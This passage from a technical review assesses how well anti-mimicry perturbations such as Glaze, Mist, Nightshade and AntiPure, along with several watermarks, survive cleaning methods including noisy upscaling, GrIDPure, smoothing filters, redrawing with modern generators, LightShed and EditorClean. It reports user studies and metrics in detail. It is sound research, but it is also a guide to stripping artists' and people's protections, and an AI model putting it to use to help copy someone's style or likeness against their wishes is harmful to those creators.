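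Such noise can disrupt transformers too, since noise that the team recomputed for Step1X-Edit disrupted its edits. The old noise more likely failed because it was made for a different model. Fine-tuning could turn out differently from editing, because a model that trains on the same faint pattern hundreds of times may learn it even if the pattern wouldn't affect a single edit. But Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX differ from the old surrogate models in every column of the table at the start of this section. An artist who relies on noise made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 therefore has little reason to expect protection against a copier who trains on FLUX.

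There also seem to be no tests of whether style protections computed on FLUX or Stable Diffusion 3 still work against copiers who use SDXL or Stable Diffusion 1.5. Old models remain available, so a tool that works only on the newest model would not protect artists from anyone using an earlier one.

Without training a model, a researcher could pass original and protected pictures through each new encoder and measure whether the noise still moves the latents towards the target style or pattern. If they hardly move, noise such as Glaze's or Mist's has little chance of working on that model. If they do move, someone would still have to train on the pictures to see whether the protection holds, because Glaze lost much of its effect under an ordinary training script even with the encoder unchanged.

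## Cleaning protected images before training

Even if a perturbation suits the copier's model and training method, the copier can process the pictures before training to try to remove the perturbation's effect while keeping the artwork. Researchers call this cleaning, or purification. The copier doesn't need to know which tool the artist used.

### Adding random noise

The simplest kind of cleaning adds random noise to the protected picture. In the earlier toy encoder, a calculated perturbation of 8/255 raised one latent value by 0.30. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, on the same scale from 0 to 1, is about three times as strong at each pixel. But most of its contributions cancel, so it typically moves the latent value by only

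$$\sqrt{192} \times 0.05 \times 0.1 \approx 0.07$$

If encoders were linear, added noise would leave most of the perturbation's effect in place. Real encoders are nonlinear, and the defender fits each perturbation to one exact picture, so the encoder may respond to the perturbation differently once noise changes that picture. The noise also varies from picture to picture, which probably makes it harder for the generator to learn a pattern that the protected pictures share.

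Adding noise to protected images before training helps the copier modestly. Hönig and colleagues asked people to compare the quality of imitations made from protected and unprotected art. When the art was protected with Mist, people preferred the imitation made from protected art in 9.0% of comparisons. Adding noise before training raised this to 21.0%. The perturbation is still in the picture, and the generator also trains on the visible grain that the noise adds.

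### DiffPure and GrIDPure

Adding noise and then removing it works better. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2022) introduced DiffPure to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples. DiffPure adds a limited amount of Gaussian noise to a picture, then removes it with a diffusion model. The model has learned what ordinary pictures look like, so it tends to remove a faint perturbation along with the noise and fill in typical detail instead.

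Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise always brings the distributions of clean and perturbed pictures closer together. The case of a single picture $x$ and its protected version $x+\delta$ is easy to work out. After the noise, each becomes a Gaussian distribution with variance $1-\bar{\alpha}$, and their centres lie $\sqrt{\bar{\alpha}}\,\|\delta\|$ apart. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how different two distributions are, is then

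$$\frac{\bar{\alpha}}{1-\bar{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{\|\delta\|^2}{2}$$

A lower $\bar{\alpha}$ means more noise. When $\bar{\alpha}$ falls from 0.99 to 0.90, the first fraction falls from 99 to 9, so the divergence becomes 11 times smaller.

The same noise also hides the artwork. Nie and colleagues derived a limit on how far the cleaned picture $\hat{x}$ can end up from the original. It holds with high probability if the denoiser's outputs stay within a fixed range, and in the notation used here it reads

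$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + C_1\sqrt{\frac{1-\bar{\alpha}}{\bar{\alpha}}} + \frac{C_2}{2}\ln\frac{1}{\bar{\alpha}}$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. For the same change from 0.99 to 0.90, the square root rises from 0.10 to 0.33. The limit only ever grows with more noise, so it describes the damage that cleaning can do and doesn't prove that the cleaned picture is closer to the original than the protected one was.

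*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that cleaning rarely reverses a perturbation and often just smooths the affected areas. A classifier can tolerate a lot of this damage, because a slightly altered picture of a dog can still be classified as a dog, but someone copying an artist's style needs the linework and brushstrokes that smoothing can remove.

Zhao, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *Can Protective Perturbation Safeguard Personal Data from Being Exploited by Stable Diffusion?*, adapted DiffPure for copiers. They found that a little noise left some of the perturbation in place, while a lot of noise changed the structure of detailed artworks. The available cleaning models also typically worked at 256 by 256 pixels, which is too small for training Stable Diffusion. Their method, GrIDPure, repeats a mild version of DiffPure:

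1. It cuts the picture into overlapping tiles, so that every part appears in at least two of them.
2. It adds a little noise to each tile and removes it with a diffusion model.
3. It joins the tiles and averages them where they overlap.
4. It mixes the result with the picture from the start of the round, then begins again.

On pictures protected with AdvDM, GrIDPure's output scored 30.6 decibels for fidelity to the originals, compared with 22 to 23 for DiffPure. GrIDPure's advantage is less clear in the images generated by a copier's model trained on the cleaned pictures. For portraits with AdvDM noise, the FID (higher means more disruption) was 425 without cleaning, 121 after GrIDPure, 130 after JPEG compression and 119 after blurring. For paintings, the scores were, in the same order, 251, 203, 211 and 218. Ordinary compression or blurring therefore removed most of the measured effect on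 portraits, and GrIDPure's main benefit was preserving more of the picture.

Zhao, Duan and colleagues acknowledge that GrIDPure suits photos and modern-style artworks better than oil paintings, because it can remove paint texture along with the perturbation.

How well DiffPure cleans an image also depends on the diffusion model it uses. Mist's developers reported that their tool withstood DiffPure, but Hönig and colleagues point out that this test used an outdated, low-resolution model. DiffPure worked much better with SDXL. Zhao, Zhai and colleagues later built a cleaner on a newer generator, and training on the Mist and PhotoGuard pictures it cleaned worked nearly as well as training on unprotected ones.

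### Why upscaling needs noise

An upscaler enlarges a picture and predicts fine detail that the smaller version lacks. Hönig and colleagues found that upscaling a protected picture roughly preserves the perturbation rather than replacing it with new detail, because the upscaler treats the perturbation as part of the picture. Glaze's developers had tested compressing the picture as a JPEG file before upscaling it, in which case the upscaler magnifies the compression marks.

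Hönig and colleagues instead propose noisy upscaling, which adds Gaussian noise to the image before upscaling it. This suits the Stable Diffusion upscaler because its developers trained it on noisy pictures and gave it each picture's noise level. Given a noisy picture and its noise level, the upscaler rebuilds the fine detail instead of copying it. Most of the perturbation is in that detail, so it disappears with the noise.

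The two steps work together because noise alone covers the perturbation without removing it, and upscaling alone keeps it. Hönig and colleagues base this explanation on how the cleaned pictures looked and did not measure how much of the perturbation remained, but their user study shows that the combination works. Cleaning took under four minutes per picture, so a copier could clean 18 pictures in just over an hour.

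### The user study of Hönig and colleagues

The study, presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2025, covered five contemporary artists and five historical ones, including Albrecht Dürer and Edward Hopper. The team protected 18 pictures by each artist with Anti-DreamBooth, Glaze 1.1.1 or Mist. They then fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on these pictures, either directly (naive mimicry) or after applying one of several countermeasures. Each resulting model generated pictures for ten prompts, such as "a shoe" and "an astronaut riding a horse".

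For every prompt, five paid online raters compared the picture with one from a model trained on the artist's unprotected work. They also saw examples of the artist's real pictures. They chose which picture had higher quality and, separately, which fitted the artist's style better regardless of quality. The success rate is the share of answers that favoured the imitation made from protected art. A rate of 50% means the protection had no visible effect, while a rate near 0% means it worked very well.

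| Question and protection | Naive mimicry | Added noise | DiffPure | Noisy upscaling | Best of four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, Anti-DreamBooth | 11.6% | 20.6% | 26.6% | 45.0% | 56.6% |
| Quality, Glaze | 22.2% | 29.6% | 32.0% | 39.4% | 56.6% |
| Quality, Mist | 9.0% | 21.0% | 35.8% | 42.8% | 62.0% |
| Style, Anti-DreamBooth | 21.8% | 31.2% | 31.0% | 44.0% | 52.4% |
| Style, Glaze | 30.8% | 35.4% | 37.6% | 41.6% | 51.2% |
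| Style, Mist | 19.4% | 35.4% | 37.4% | 44.2% | 53.4% |

Noisy upscaling was the most effective single method on both questions for all three tools. IMPRESS++, a fourth method that also intervenes when the model generates pictures, was more complex and did no better overall.

Hönig and colleagues conclude that copiers can easily bypass all three protections. This is a fair practical judgment, but after noisy upscaling alone, the imitations could still be told apart from those made from unprotected art. Glaze's 39.4% means that raters preferred the imitation from unprotected art about three times in five. Each figure in the table rests on 500 answers, which would usually give a 95% margin of error of about four percentage points. The margin is somewhat larger here because five people judged each pair, but 39.4% is still clearly below 50%.

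Careless raters could have made the cleaning look more successful than it was, because random answers pull every rate towards 50%. If the true rate were 30% and a fifth of the answers were random, the measured rate would be 34%. Answers in a pilot study were barely better than chance, so the team added a training session and control questions with known answers, and kept only raters who got at least 80% of the controls right. The low rates for naive mimicry show that the remaining raters could see damage.

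### The best of four attempts

The last column of the table assumes that a copier tries all four countermeasures and keeps the best picture for each prompt. All its rates are above 50%, probably because the copier chooses from four attempts, while the comparison picture from unprotected art is a single attempt. The rates therefore don't show that protected art gives better imitations than unprotected art.

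Part of the effect comes from chance in the votes. Suppose four methods each have a true success rate of 40%, and five raters vote independently on each picture. If someone reports only the score of the picture with the most votes, that score will average about 62%. The study's selection appears to have combined the quality and style votes, which would make the effect smaller than in this example.

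A copier can try several methods and choose among them, so the column is relevant to what an artist faces. It is less useful for measuring how much protection remains, because that would require four attempts with the model trained on unprotected art as well.

### Differences between artists

Noisy upscaling worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). This matters because Glaze's developers had criticized IMPRESS, the method IMPRESS++ builds on, for having little effect on artists whose styles the base model hadn't already learned.

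Results varied much more between individual artists. The figures below are success rates for quality on images protected with Glaze. The study identifies most of the contemporary artists only by number.

| Artist | Naive mimicry | Noisy upscaling |
|---|---|---|
| Contemporary artist 1 | 8% | 12% |
| Contemporary artist 4 | 22% | 54% |
| Edward Hopper | 26% | 56% |
| Edvard Munch | 40% | 38% |
| Anna Ostroumova-Lebedeva | 42% | 34% |

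Each figure is based on 50 answers, so a difference of several points may be chance, but the gap between the two contemporary artists is too large to be. For Munch and Ostroumova-Lebedeva, raters found Glaze fairly weak even before cleaning, and cleaning didn't improve the imitations.

Hönig and colleagues found that cleaning helped least where the model also imitated the unprotected art badly, as with contemporary artist 1. In pairs where all five raters preferred the imitation based on unprotected art, the researchers found that the one based on cleaned art was often free of visible damage too, but neither matched the artist's style. Poor imitation doesn't fully explain why cleaning helped so little. If both imitations had been equally poor, raters should have split about evenly, but 88% of their answers favoured the quality of the one based on unprotected art. Some of the protection probably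 survived for this artist. The tools give artists no way to check in advance whether their own images will resist cleaning as well.

### What counts as a successful imitation

The Glaze studies and the study by Hönig and colleagues reached different conclusions partly because they measured different things. Shan and colleagues asked artists to judge the imitations because paid online raters may lack the expertise. Hönig and colleagues agree that artists would have been better judges, but most of the artists they approached were reluctant to take part in a study that would expose weaknesses in protective tools. A few acknowledged that the imitations of their own styles were successful, but they were too few for a statistical result.

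The best choice of raters depends on the harm being measured. Artists are better at noticing that a brushstroke or a way of drawing hands is wrong. But Hönig and colleagues argue that ordinary buyers matter too, because artists can lose commissions if buyers are satisfied with an imitation.

Measured protection also depends on what raters are asked. Artists in the Glaze study rated each protection on an absolute scale, so a model that imitates everyone badly would make a protection look strong. Asking raters to compare imitations from protected and unprotected art avoids this problem, but it doesn't measure whether either imitation is good enough to threaten the artist. If both were useless, raters would prefer the one from protected art 50% of the time, which would be taken to mean no protection. An excellent imitation from protected art could lose nearly every comparison to a slightly better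 one from unprotected art and still attract customers.

Hönig and colleagues partly dealt with this by having raters judge each imitation of unprotected art by itself. The raters found the imitation successful in over 70% of cases, so most comparisons in the main study had a reasonable baseline. To compare their results with Glaze's, they reasoned that an imitation from protected art can win only if it succeeds or if the one from unprotected art fails. Adding the Glaze study's rates for these two events, about 6% and 4%, gives the upper limit of 10% mentioned earlier.

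Both teams distrust automatic scores for judging style. These scores are easy to compute and repeatable, and most later studies of cleaning rely on them. But in a later test on portraits, different scores gave opposite results for the same pictures.

### Glaze's reply and later versions

In a note responding to the study, the Glaze team confirmed that noisy upscaling significantly weakened version 1 and had some effect on version 2.0. Their main objection is that the more of Glaze's perturbation the method removes, the more of the artist's detail it removes too. They compare it to firing many small pellets at a picture and letting a generator fill in the holes. The team expects flat, smooth styles such as cartoons to be the most vulnerable, and reports that quality suffers most for faces, textured art and high-contrast work.

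The note's evidence consists of example pictures. The team first used its own version of the upscaling method, then added results from Hönig and colleagues' code, which it acknowledged produced better pictures.

Hönig and colleagues had tested for such damage by applying noisy upscaling to unprotected originals. Raters preferred the quality of the processed picture 50% of the time and its style 48.3% of the time. This is evidence against heavy damage in general, but the test covered only two pictures by each of six artists, and lay raters may not notice the loss of brush texture that an artist would. The loss of oil-paint texture with GrIDPure supports the Glaze team's point. Both teams could be right if the damage is severe for some styles and negligible for others, which would also fit the large differences between artists.

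Glaze 2.0 came out after the user study ended. Hönig and colleagues tested it on work by Stas Voloshin and found that the perturbation was more visible but noisy upscaling still allowed almost perfect imitation. They found the same for Mist's second version. These were visual checks on the work of one artist, whose cartoon style is the kind the Glaze team considers most vulnerable, so they show that cleaning could defeat the new versions but not how often.

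The team then released version 2.1 with short-term changes meant to counter noisy upscaling, and said it protected images better than earlier versions. There seems to be no independent user study of that claim.

The Glaze website still says that cropping, compressing, smoothing or adding noise doesn't break the protection. The user study partly supports this for added noise alone, which raised Glaze's rates by only five to seven points. The site lists IMPRESS and noisy upscaling as the two known attacks, but doesn't mention GrIDPure, which Zhao, Duan and colleagues had already tested on Glaze in 2023.

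### Simple filters against newer protections

*Fragile by Design*, a study by Chen, Zhang and colleagues presented at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, tested four protections for portraits: Anti-DreamBooth and three methods that build on it. SimAC chooses more carefully which denoising steps to disrupt, DisDiff attacks the link between words and image, and HF-ADB adds stronger noise to areas of fine detail. The team cleaned the protected photos and then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them with DreamBooth.

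Besides DiffPure and GrIDPure, the tests included two ordinary smoothing filters that involve no trained model. One averages each pixel with neighbours of similar colour, which removes faint texture but keeps edges sharp. The scores in the table measure how closely the generated faces matched the real person, so a lower score means better protection. Training on unprotected photos gave a score of 0.69.

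| Protection | No cleaning | Smoothing filters | DiffPure | GrIDPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-DreamBooth | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| HF-ADB | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| SimAC | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| DisDiff | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The filters removed the protection of SimAC and DisDiff. With a different prompt, SimAC had kept detectable faces out of all the generated images, but after filtering, only 13% had no detectable face, the same share as with unprotected photos. HF-ADB's noise tended to remain after cleaning, but it barely protected the person even before that.

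These numbers come from a single person and 30 generated images per prompt, although Chen and colleagues say the pattern held for others. They also show that automatic scores can disagree about whether cleaning worked. Cleaning Anti-DreamBooth photos with GrIDPure raised the likeness from 0.40 to 0.66, which suggests that the protection had nearly vanished. But a standard image-quality score got worse, from 36.9 to 46.2, which suggests that the protection had become stronger.

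The results may not carry over fully to art. A face is still recognizable after smoothing, but a painter's style may depend on the texture that the filters remove.

### Noise designed to withstand cleaning

A defender who expects cleaning can try to include it when computing the noise. Zhao, Duan and colleagues did this with DiffPure and AdvDM, using the gradient of the whole process. Before cleaning, the new perturbation was weaker than the original, and it still didn't survive the cleaning.

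One obstacle is the memory needed to compute gradients through the cleaning model. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found that tracking five denoising steps of a 2-gigabyte cleaning model took up to 25 gigabytes of memory. A common shortcut is to compute the gradient as if the cleaner returned its input unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, this works reasonably well for blurring and JPEG compression but much less well for diffusion-based cleaning, which noticeably changes even unprotected pictures.

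The randomness of cleaning is another obstacle for defenders. Yang and colleagues cleaned a picture and its perturbed version 100 times each. The results varied far more between runs than the two pictures had differed before cleaning, so a defender can hardly steer the cleaned picture towards a precise target.

AntiPure is designed to make the cleaning itself go wrong. This is harder than disrupting the training of a model meant to copy an artist's work. The cleaning model works directly on pixels, so it has no image encoder to exploit. Its weights are fixed, so it can't learn a false pattern from the protected pictures. And because cleaning adds only a little noise, the picture's layout stays fixed and only the fine detail can change.

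AntiPure's perturbation raises the cleaning model's prediction error, as AdvDM's does for a generator. It also increases the fine detail in small patches of the model's predicted picture, which leaves a faint grid after cleaning. Finally, it makes the model's predictions for different noise levels more alike, so the model responds less accurately to the amount of noise present.

Yang and colleagues tested it on portraits. They limited the noise to the equivalent of 8/255, cleaned the photos with GrIDPure and trained with DreamBooth. Unprotected photos without cleaning gave an FID of 37 and a likeness of 0.69. The table shows the results for protected photos as the number of cleaning rounds increased.

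| Cleaning rounds | FID, Anti-DreamBooth | FID, AntiPure | Likeness, Anti-DreamBooth | Likeness, AntiPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 125 | 54 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 20 | 85 | 60 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| 30 | 81 | 69 | 0.65 | 0.61 |
| 40 | 77 | 78 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

More cleaning removed Anti-DreamBooth's effect but strengthened AntiPure's. AntiPure's protection is still partial, since a likeness of 0.60 is not far below 0.69. Yang and colleagues say they aim to make fakes easier to recognize, not to hide a person's identity. A copier who suspects AntiPure can also weaken the protection by cleaning less, since after ten rounds AntiPure's FID was less than half of Anti-DreamBooth's.

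AntiPure requires full access to the cleaning model, and its developers leave improving its performance against unknown cleaning models to future work. They tested it only on images of faces. StyleGuard's earlier results against cleaning with noise and upscaling are more encouraging for paintings, but they rely mainly on automatic scores.

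## Newer generators and trained removers as cleaning tools

A copier can also clean protected pictures with a modern image generator, even if an older model does the copying. The generator redraws each picture, and the copier trains the older model on the new versions. Like noisy upscaling, this replaces the fine detail that carries the noise, but it works with any general-purpose generator that accepts a picture. The copier can instead train a program to recognize and subtract a particular protection tool's noise.

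### Why redrawing removes the noise

In the earlier toy example, the noise left a latent value unchanged in an encoder whose weights agreed in sign with the surrogate's only half the time. That encoder's decoder receives only the latent, so it produces the same pixels as it would from the original picture. The new picture no longer contains the noise, so if the copier passes it through the surrogate's encoder, the latent value there is back to normal too.

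In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao and colleagues contrast this with attacks on classifiers. Noise that fails to fool a second classifier stays in the picture and still fools the first one. But a generator that the noise doesn't affect can return a clean picture, which the copier can use with any model, including the one the noise was made for. To prevent this, the noise would have to work on every generator that can redraw a picture well, while the copier needs to find only one on which it fails.

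Real encoders keep some of the adversarial noise, and newer ones with more latent channels may keep more of it. Redrawing with a diffusion model therefore usually includes a second step, in which the program adds random noise to the latent and the denoiser removes it. Choosing how much random noise to add involves the same trade-off as with DiffPure, but a newer generator was trained on far more pictures than the models in most DiffPure tests, so it can rebuild more of what the random noise hides.

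### Five ordinary generators against six protections

In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 and the image generator in GPT-4o as cleaning tools. They gave each model a short text instruction, without retraining it or adapting it to any protection. OpenAI released the newest of the five in 2025, so current generators may clean even better.

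The team ran eight case studies on six protections. Three used Mist, the only one of the six meant to stop a generator from learning an artist's work. PRC, VINE and Tree-Ring are watermarks, hidden signals that let someone check where a picture came from. UnGANable protects photos of faces from an older type of generator. SIREN marks training pictures, and the mark carries over into the output of any model fine-tuned on them, so an artist can prove the copying. The team didn't test whether redrawing removes Glaze's or Nightshade's noise.

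The table shows results for three of the protections. The first column gives the share of faces that the older generator could reproduce recognizably, so a higher number means better cleaning. In the other two columns, a lower number means better cleaning.

| Cleaning model | Faces reproduced despite UnGANable | PRC watermark still detected | SIREN's mark still detected after training |
|---|---|---|---|
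| None | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 63% | 88% | 15% |
| SDXL | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 78% | 26% | 0.1% |
| FLUX.1 | 76% | 26% | 2% |

SIREN's result is the most relevant to artists because its mark, like a protective perturbation, has to survive fine-tuning. Redrawing the pictures before training removed the mark almost completely.

Pleimling and colleagues conclude that more advanced generators remove protections better. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was the weakest model on all three protections, but SDXL removed the PRC watermark completely, while the two newer models left it in about a quarter of the pictures. FLUX, however, changed the pictures less than SDXL, with a fidelity of 28 decibels compared with 24. When the team used GPT-4o on 100 of the pictures that FLUX had failed to clean, the overall detection rate fell from 26% to 6%.

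Some of these protections were fragile to begin with. Ordinary blurring defeated UnGANable for 63% of the faces, about as often as Stable Diffusion 1.5 did. For each protection, the table gives the result from the best of eight instructions. A copier without the originals couldn't measure which instruction worked best, although the choice made only a moderate difference in the UnGANable tests.

The team also found that generators working on latents usually cleaned images better than DiffPure, which works directly on pixels, and took this as evidence that compression into a latent helps remove noise. Compression may help, but their version of DiffPure used older models trained on much narrower collections of pictures, so the comparison can't separate the effect of compression from the effect of a better generator.

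### Van Gogh paintings with Mist's noise

For one of the Mist studies, the team compared FLUX with INSIGHT, a specialized cleaning method that An, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Invisible Protection against Unauthorized Image Usage in Stable Diffusion*, had designed for this purpose. INSIGHT starts from the fact that protective noise affects models but hardly affects people. The copier photographs the protected picture with a camera, which loses some of the noise but keeps what a person would see. The program then adjusts the protected picture to make this difference small:

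$$\|\mathcal{E}(x')-\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{photo}})\|_2^2-\|\mathcal{E}(x')-\mathcal{E}(x_{\text{prot}})\|_2^2$$

Here $x'$ is the adjusted picture, and the other two are the photo and the protected picture. Reducing the first term brings the adjusted picture's latent closer to the photo's, and the minus sign favors moving it away from the protected picture's. A separate term does the same for the denoiser's predictions. INSIGHT also limits visible changes and requires the adjusted picture to look nearly the same after encoding and decoding, as ordinary pictures do.

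An and colleagues tested INSIGHT on seven artists and nine versions of protective noise, using CLIP to judge whether imitations belonged to the right genre. Average accuracy was about 90% for models trained on unprotected paintings and 35% for those trained on protected ones. Cropping and enlarging the protected pictures raised accuracy to 59%, and INSIGHT raised it to roughly 83%. An earlier method, IMPRESS, worked well on Glaze but could make Mist's pattern stronger. IMPRESS changes a picture until it matches its own encoded and decoded version, and adding more of the pattern is one way to do that.

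Pleimling and colleagues cleaned 19 Mist-protected Van Gogh paintings with each method, trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the results with DreamBooth, and generated 1,000 pictures. CLIP then ranked 40 possible genres for each picture, with post-impressionism as the correct answer.

| Cleaning method | Correct genre ranked first | Correct genre in the top three | Fidelity of training pictures to the originals (decibels) |
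|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.3% | 25.9 |
| INSIGHT | 0.7% | 48.2% | 17.9 |
| FLUX | 4.1% | 74.6% | 19.6 |

FLUX did much better than INSIGHT, and it used neither photos nor any knowledge of Mist. The top-three score rose from well below the 7.5% expected by chance to about three-quarters. But CLIP still ranked post-impressionism first for only one picture in 25. The team gives no score for a model trained on the unprotected paintings, so it is hard to say how close the imitations came to those a copier could make without Mist. The 90% in the INSIGHT study came from a separate experiment and can't substitute for that score.

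The sample is also small, at 19 paintings by one artist. The team asked the INSIGHT researchers for more paintings, but they couldn't supply any. The 1,000 generated pictures don't make up for this, since they all depend on the same 19 paintings.

The fidelity scores show that the paintings FLUX had cleaned were further from the originals, pixel by pixel, than the paintings with Mist's noise still in them. FLUX had replaced a small, harmful change with a larger but mostly harmless one. We can't tell from a genre label whether FLUX kept Van Gogh's own brushwork or replaced it with something that merely looks post-impressionist, and no artists judged the results, so the change may not have been harmless to his style.

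### LightShed learns the noise itself

A trained remover is meant to find the noise and take away only that, whereas redrawing replaces the whole picture. *GLEAN* (2024) applied this approach to Glaze, isolating the noise instead of running the picture through a latent diffusion model. In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a remover that a copier can train for several protections at once.

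Their method relies on the protection tools being publicly available. Anyone can run ordinary pictures through Nightshade and have a clean and a protected version of each. The two versions differ by the noise, so a neural network can learn from these pairs what Nightshade's noise looks like. Foerster told Fast Company Middle East that the noise differs from picture to picture, "but it's still the same process that is applied".

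The network is an autoencoder, which compresses its input and then builds an output from the compressed version. As *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* explains, the first half learns to suppress the picture's content and the second half learns to rebuild the noise. LightShed then works in three steps:

1. It takes a new picture and produces an estimate of the noise, $\hat{\delta}$.
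2. It measures the entropy of this estimate, which is a measure of how varied its values are. A blank estimate has an entropy of 0 bits, while one in which four values are equally common has 2 bits. If the entropy is above a threshold, LightShed treats the picture as protected.
3. It subtracts the estimate from the picture, $x_{\text{clean}} = x - \hat{\delta}$.

Suppose Nightshade raised a colour value from 120 to 128. If LightShed estimates the change as +7, subtracting it gives a cleaned value of 121. Unlike redrawing, this subtraction should leave the artist's detail almost untouched if the estimate is good.

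Foerster and colleagues report that LightShed detected 99.98% of pictures treated with Nightshade and didn't wrongly flag any clean ones. They also report that it removed Nightshade's noise effectively and that a single trained model could recognize noise from several tools.

The detection rate is a serious problem for Nightshade, even without the removal step. By the rough estimate in the section on Nightshade, a full-scale attack on one word might take 4,800 poisoned pictures. At a detection rate of 99.98%, about one would get past the filter. A company could discard the rest without losing many clean pictures. That would be a good outcome for some artists, since the company would no longer be training on their work. But a company that also used the removal step could still train on the pictures.

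Detection alone is less useful to someone fine-tuning a model on one artist's work, because discarding the protected images may leave nothing to train on. They also need to remove the noise successfully.

The rate also depends on having examples from the right tool. The Glaze team's much less accurate detector had only 20 known originals to learn from, while LightShed's network can learn from as many pairs as its user wants to make. If a tool's developers change the noise, the copier can run the new version on more pictures and train again. Keeping the tool secret would prevent this but would also stop artists from using it. Glaze's *Protecting Artists from Generative AI* lists version 2.2 as the latest and describes it as adding support for newer graphics cards, not as changing the noise.

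For now, copiers can't freely download LightShed, because its developers share the code only by request and for research, according to the LightShed project page. A copier with some technical skill could still build a similar program from the published description. The developers told the University of Cambridge that they meant the work to encourage better protections.

### LightShed's failure on Mist

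Pleimling and colleagues tested LightShed on pictures protected with Mist and found that it didn't clean them well. LightShed's developers gave them the trained network, which had learned from examples of Nightshade, Glaze, Mist and MetaCloak. Murtuza Jadliwala worked on both studies, so the team had some access to expertise on LightShed.

The test used photos of cats instead of art. The team added Mist's noise to 100 photos, cleaned them with four methods, and used textual inversion to teach Stable Diffusion the concept from groups of five photos. In the first of two user studies, 15 people compared the generated cats with ones made from unprotected photos. Three people judged each of the 20 pairs per cleaning method, and the majority decided.

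On every question, raters preferred the cats from unprotected photos to those from photos cleaned by LightShed in a large majority of pairs. For overall realism, they did so in 90% of pairs with LightShed and 85% with noisy upscaling. With FLUX, there was no clear difference in how well the picture showed a cat. With GPT-4o, raters preferred the cats from the cleaned photos in more than 80% of pairs on questions about content and realism. In the second study, six other people compared the methods directly and preferred GPT-4o to LightShed and noisy upscaling on every question.

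Mist had little effect even before any cleaning, so these results are less damaging for it than they seem to be. Cats generated from uncleaned Mist photos were noisier than those from unprotected photos, but raters found them about as realistic and catlike. The test therefore mostly showed how much visible damage each cleaning method leaves, and could show little about how well a method restores a concept that the noise has hidden. LightShed apparently added some damage of its own.

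Subtracting the estimated noise can move an image further from the original if the estimate is wrong. If the noise raised a value from 120 to 128 but LightShed estimates the change as −8, subtracting the estimate gives 136, twice as far from the original. The team ran LightShed at a smaller image size than its usual output and used the latest version of Mist. Either could have made LightShed's estimates worse, but the team didn't test these explanations.

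LightShed's success with Nightshade does not contradict its failure here. The 99.98% figure measures how well it detects Nightshade's noise in a picture, while the cat study measures how well a generator learns after LightShed has removed a different tool's noise.

If a photo cleaned by GPT-4o trains a generator to draw better cats than the original photo did, GPT-4o must have improved the photo as well as cleaning it. That helps someone who wants a realistic cat, but GPT-4o might also tidy away the rough linework that someone copying a particular artist wants. Moderation was also an obstacle in the Tree-Ring watermark study, where OpenAI's system refused 9 of 100 harmless pictures.

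### Cleaning before editing and training

Zhao and colleagues built two cleaning methods, each trained on about 2,000 ordinary pictures and no protected ones. The first, VAE-Trans, retrains the encoder of the copier's own Stable Diffusion model to give a picture with random noise the same latent as the clean version. It leaves the decoder unchanged. The second, EditorClean, adds a small LoRA to a 12-billion-parameter FLUX model and trains it to redraw a noisy picture without the noise. EditorClean took about four hours to train on one consumer graphics card and then about a minute to clean a picture.

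The team used both on the 2,100 editing tasks described earlier, with the same noise at a budget of 16/255. Without cleaning, the FID between edits of protected and unprotected pictures was between 43 and 79. The table shows the FID after cleaning. A lower FID means the copier's edits came closer to edits of the untouched originals. The last row shows each method's effect on unprotected pictures.

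| Protection | JPEG compression | GrIDPure | VAE-Trans | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 50 | 42 | 40 | 25 |
| AdvPaint | 38 | 36 | 28 | 21 |
| DiffusionGuard | 29 | 37 | 26 | 20 |
| Mist | 47 | 38 | 34 | 30 |
| PhotoGuard | 47 | 39 | 34 | 34 |
| SDS | 39 | 34 | 31 | 22 |
| Unprotected picture | 14 | 38 | 27 | 19 |

GrIDPure scored about 38 whether or not the picture had any noise (see the last row), so it seems to have removed most of the protection but also damaged the picture. JPEG compression did little damage but left much of the noise. EditorClean's scores for AdvPaint and DiffusionGuard were within two points of its score for unprotected pictures, so almost none of their protection remained. Mist and PhotoGuard kept some of their effect, though adding more random noise before the redrawing lowered both scores to about 26.

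Zhao and colleagues attribute EditorClean's lead over GrIDPure partly to its different architecture, which the noise doesn't target. The results for unprotected pictures suggest a simpler reason, which is that EditorClean loses less detail when it redraws a picture, whether or not the picture is protected.

The results were similar when the copier edited with Stable Diffusion 2.0. At the smaller noise budget of 8/255, EditorClean's scores on version 1.5 were between 19 and 21 for all six protections, about the same as for unprotected pictures.

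The team used textual inversion to train on works by three artists, with a noise budget of 8/255. The table gives the share of imitations in which CLIP recognized the right genre.

| Protection | No cleaning | JPEG compression | GrIDPure | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 9% | 66% | 94% | 99.7% |
| Mist | 1% | 90% | 91% | 99% |
| PhotoGuard | 12% | 92% | 88% | 98% |
| SDS | 17% | 65% | 77% | 99.7% |
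| None | 99.7% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

By this measure, EditorClean removed all four protections, and JPEG compression alone removed most of the protection from Mist and PhotoGuard. The model could thus learn the genre from compressed pictures, but it produced better imitations when trained on pictures redrawn by EditorClean. For Mist, the FID was 470 without cleaning, 361 after compression and 316 after EditorClean, compared with 301 for unprotected art.

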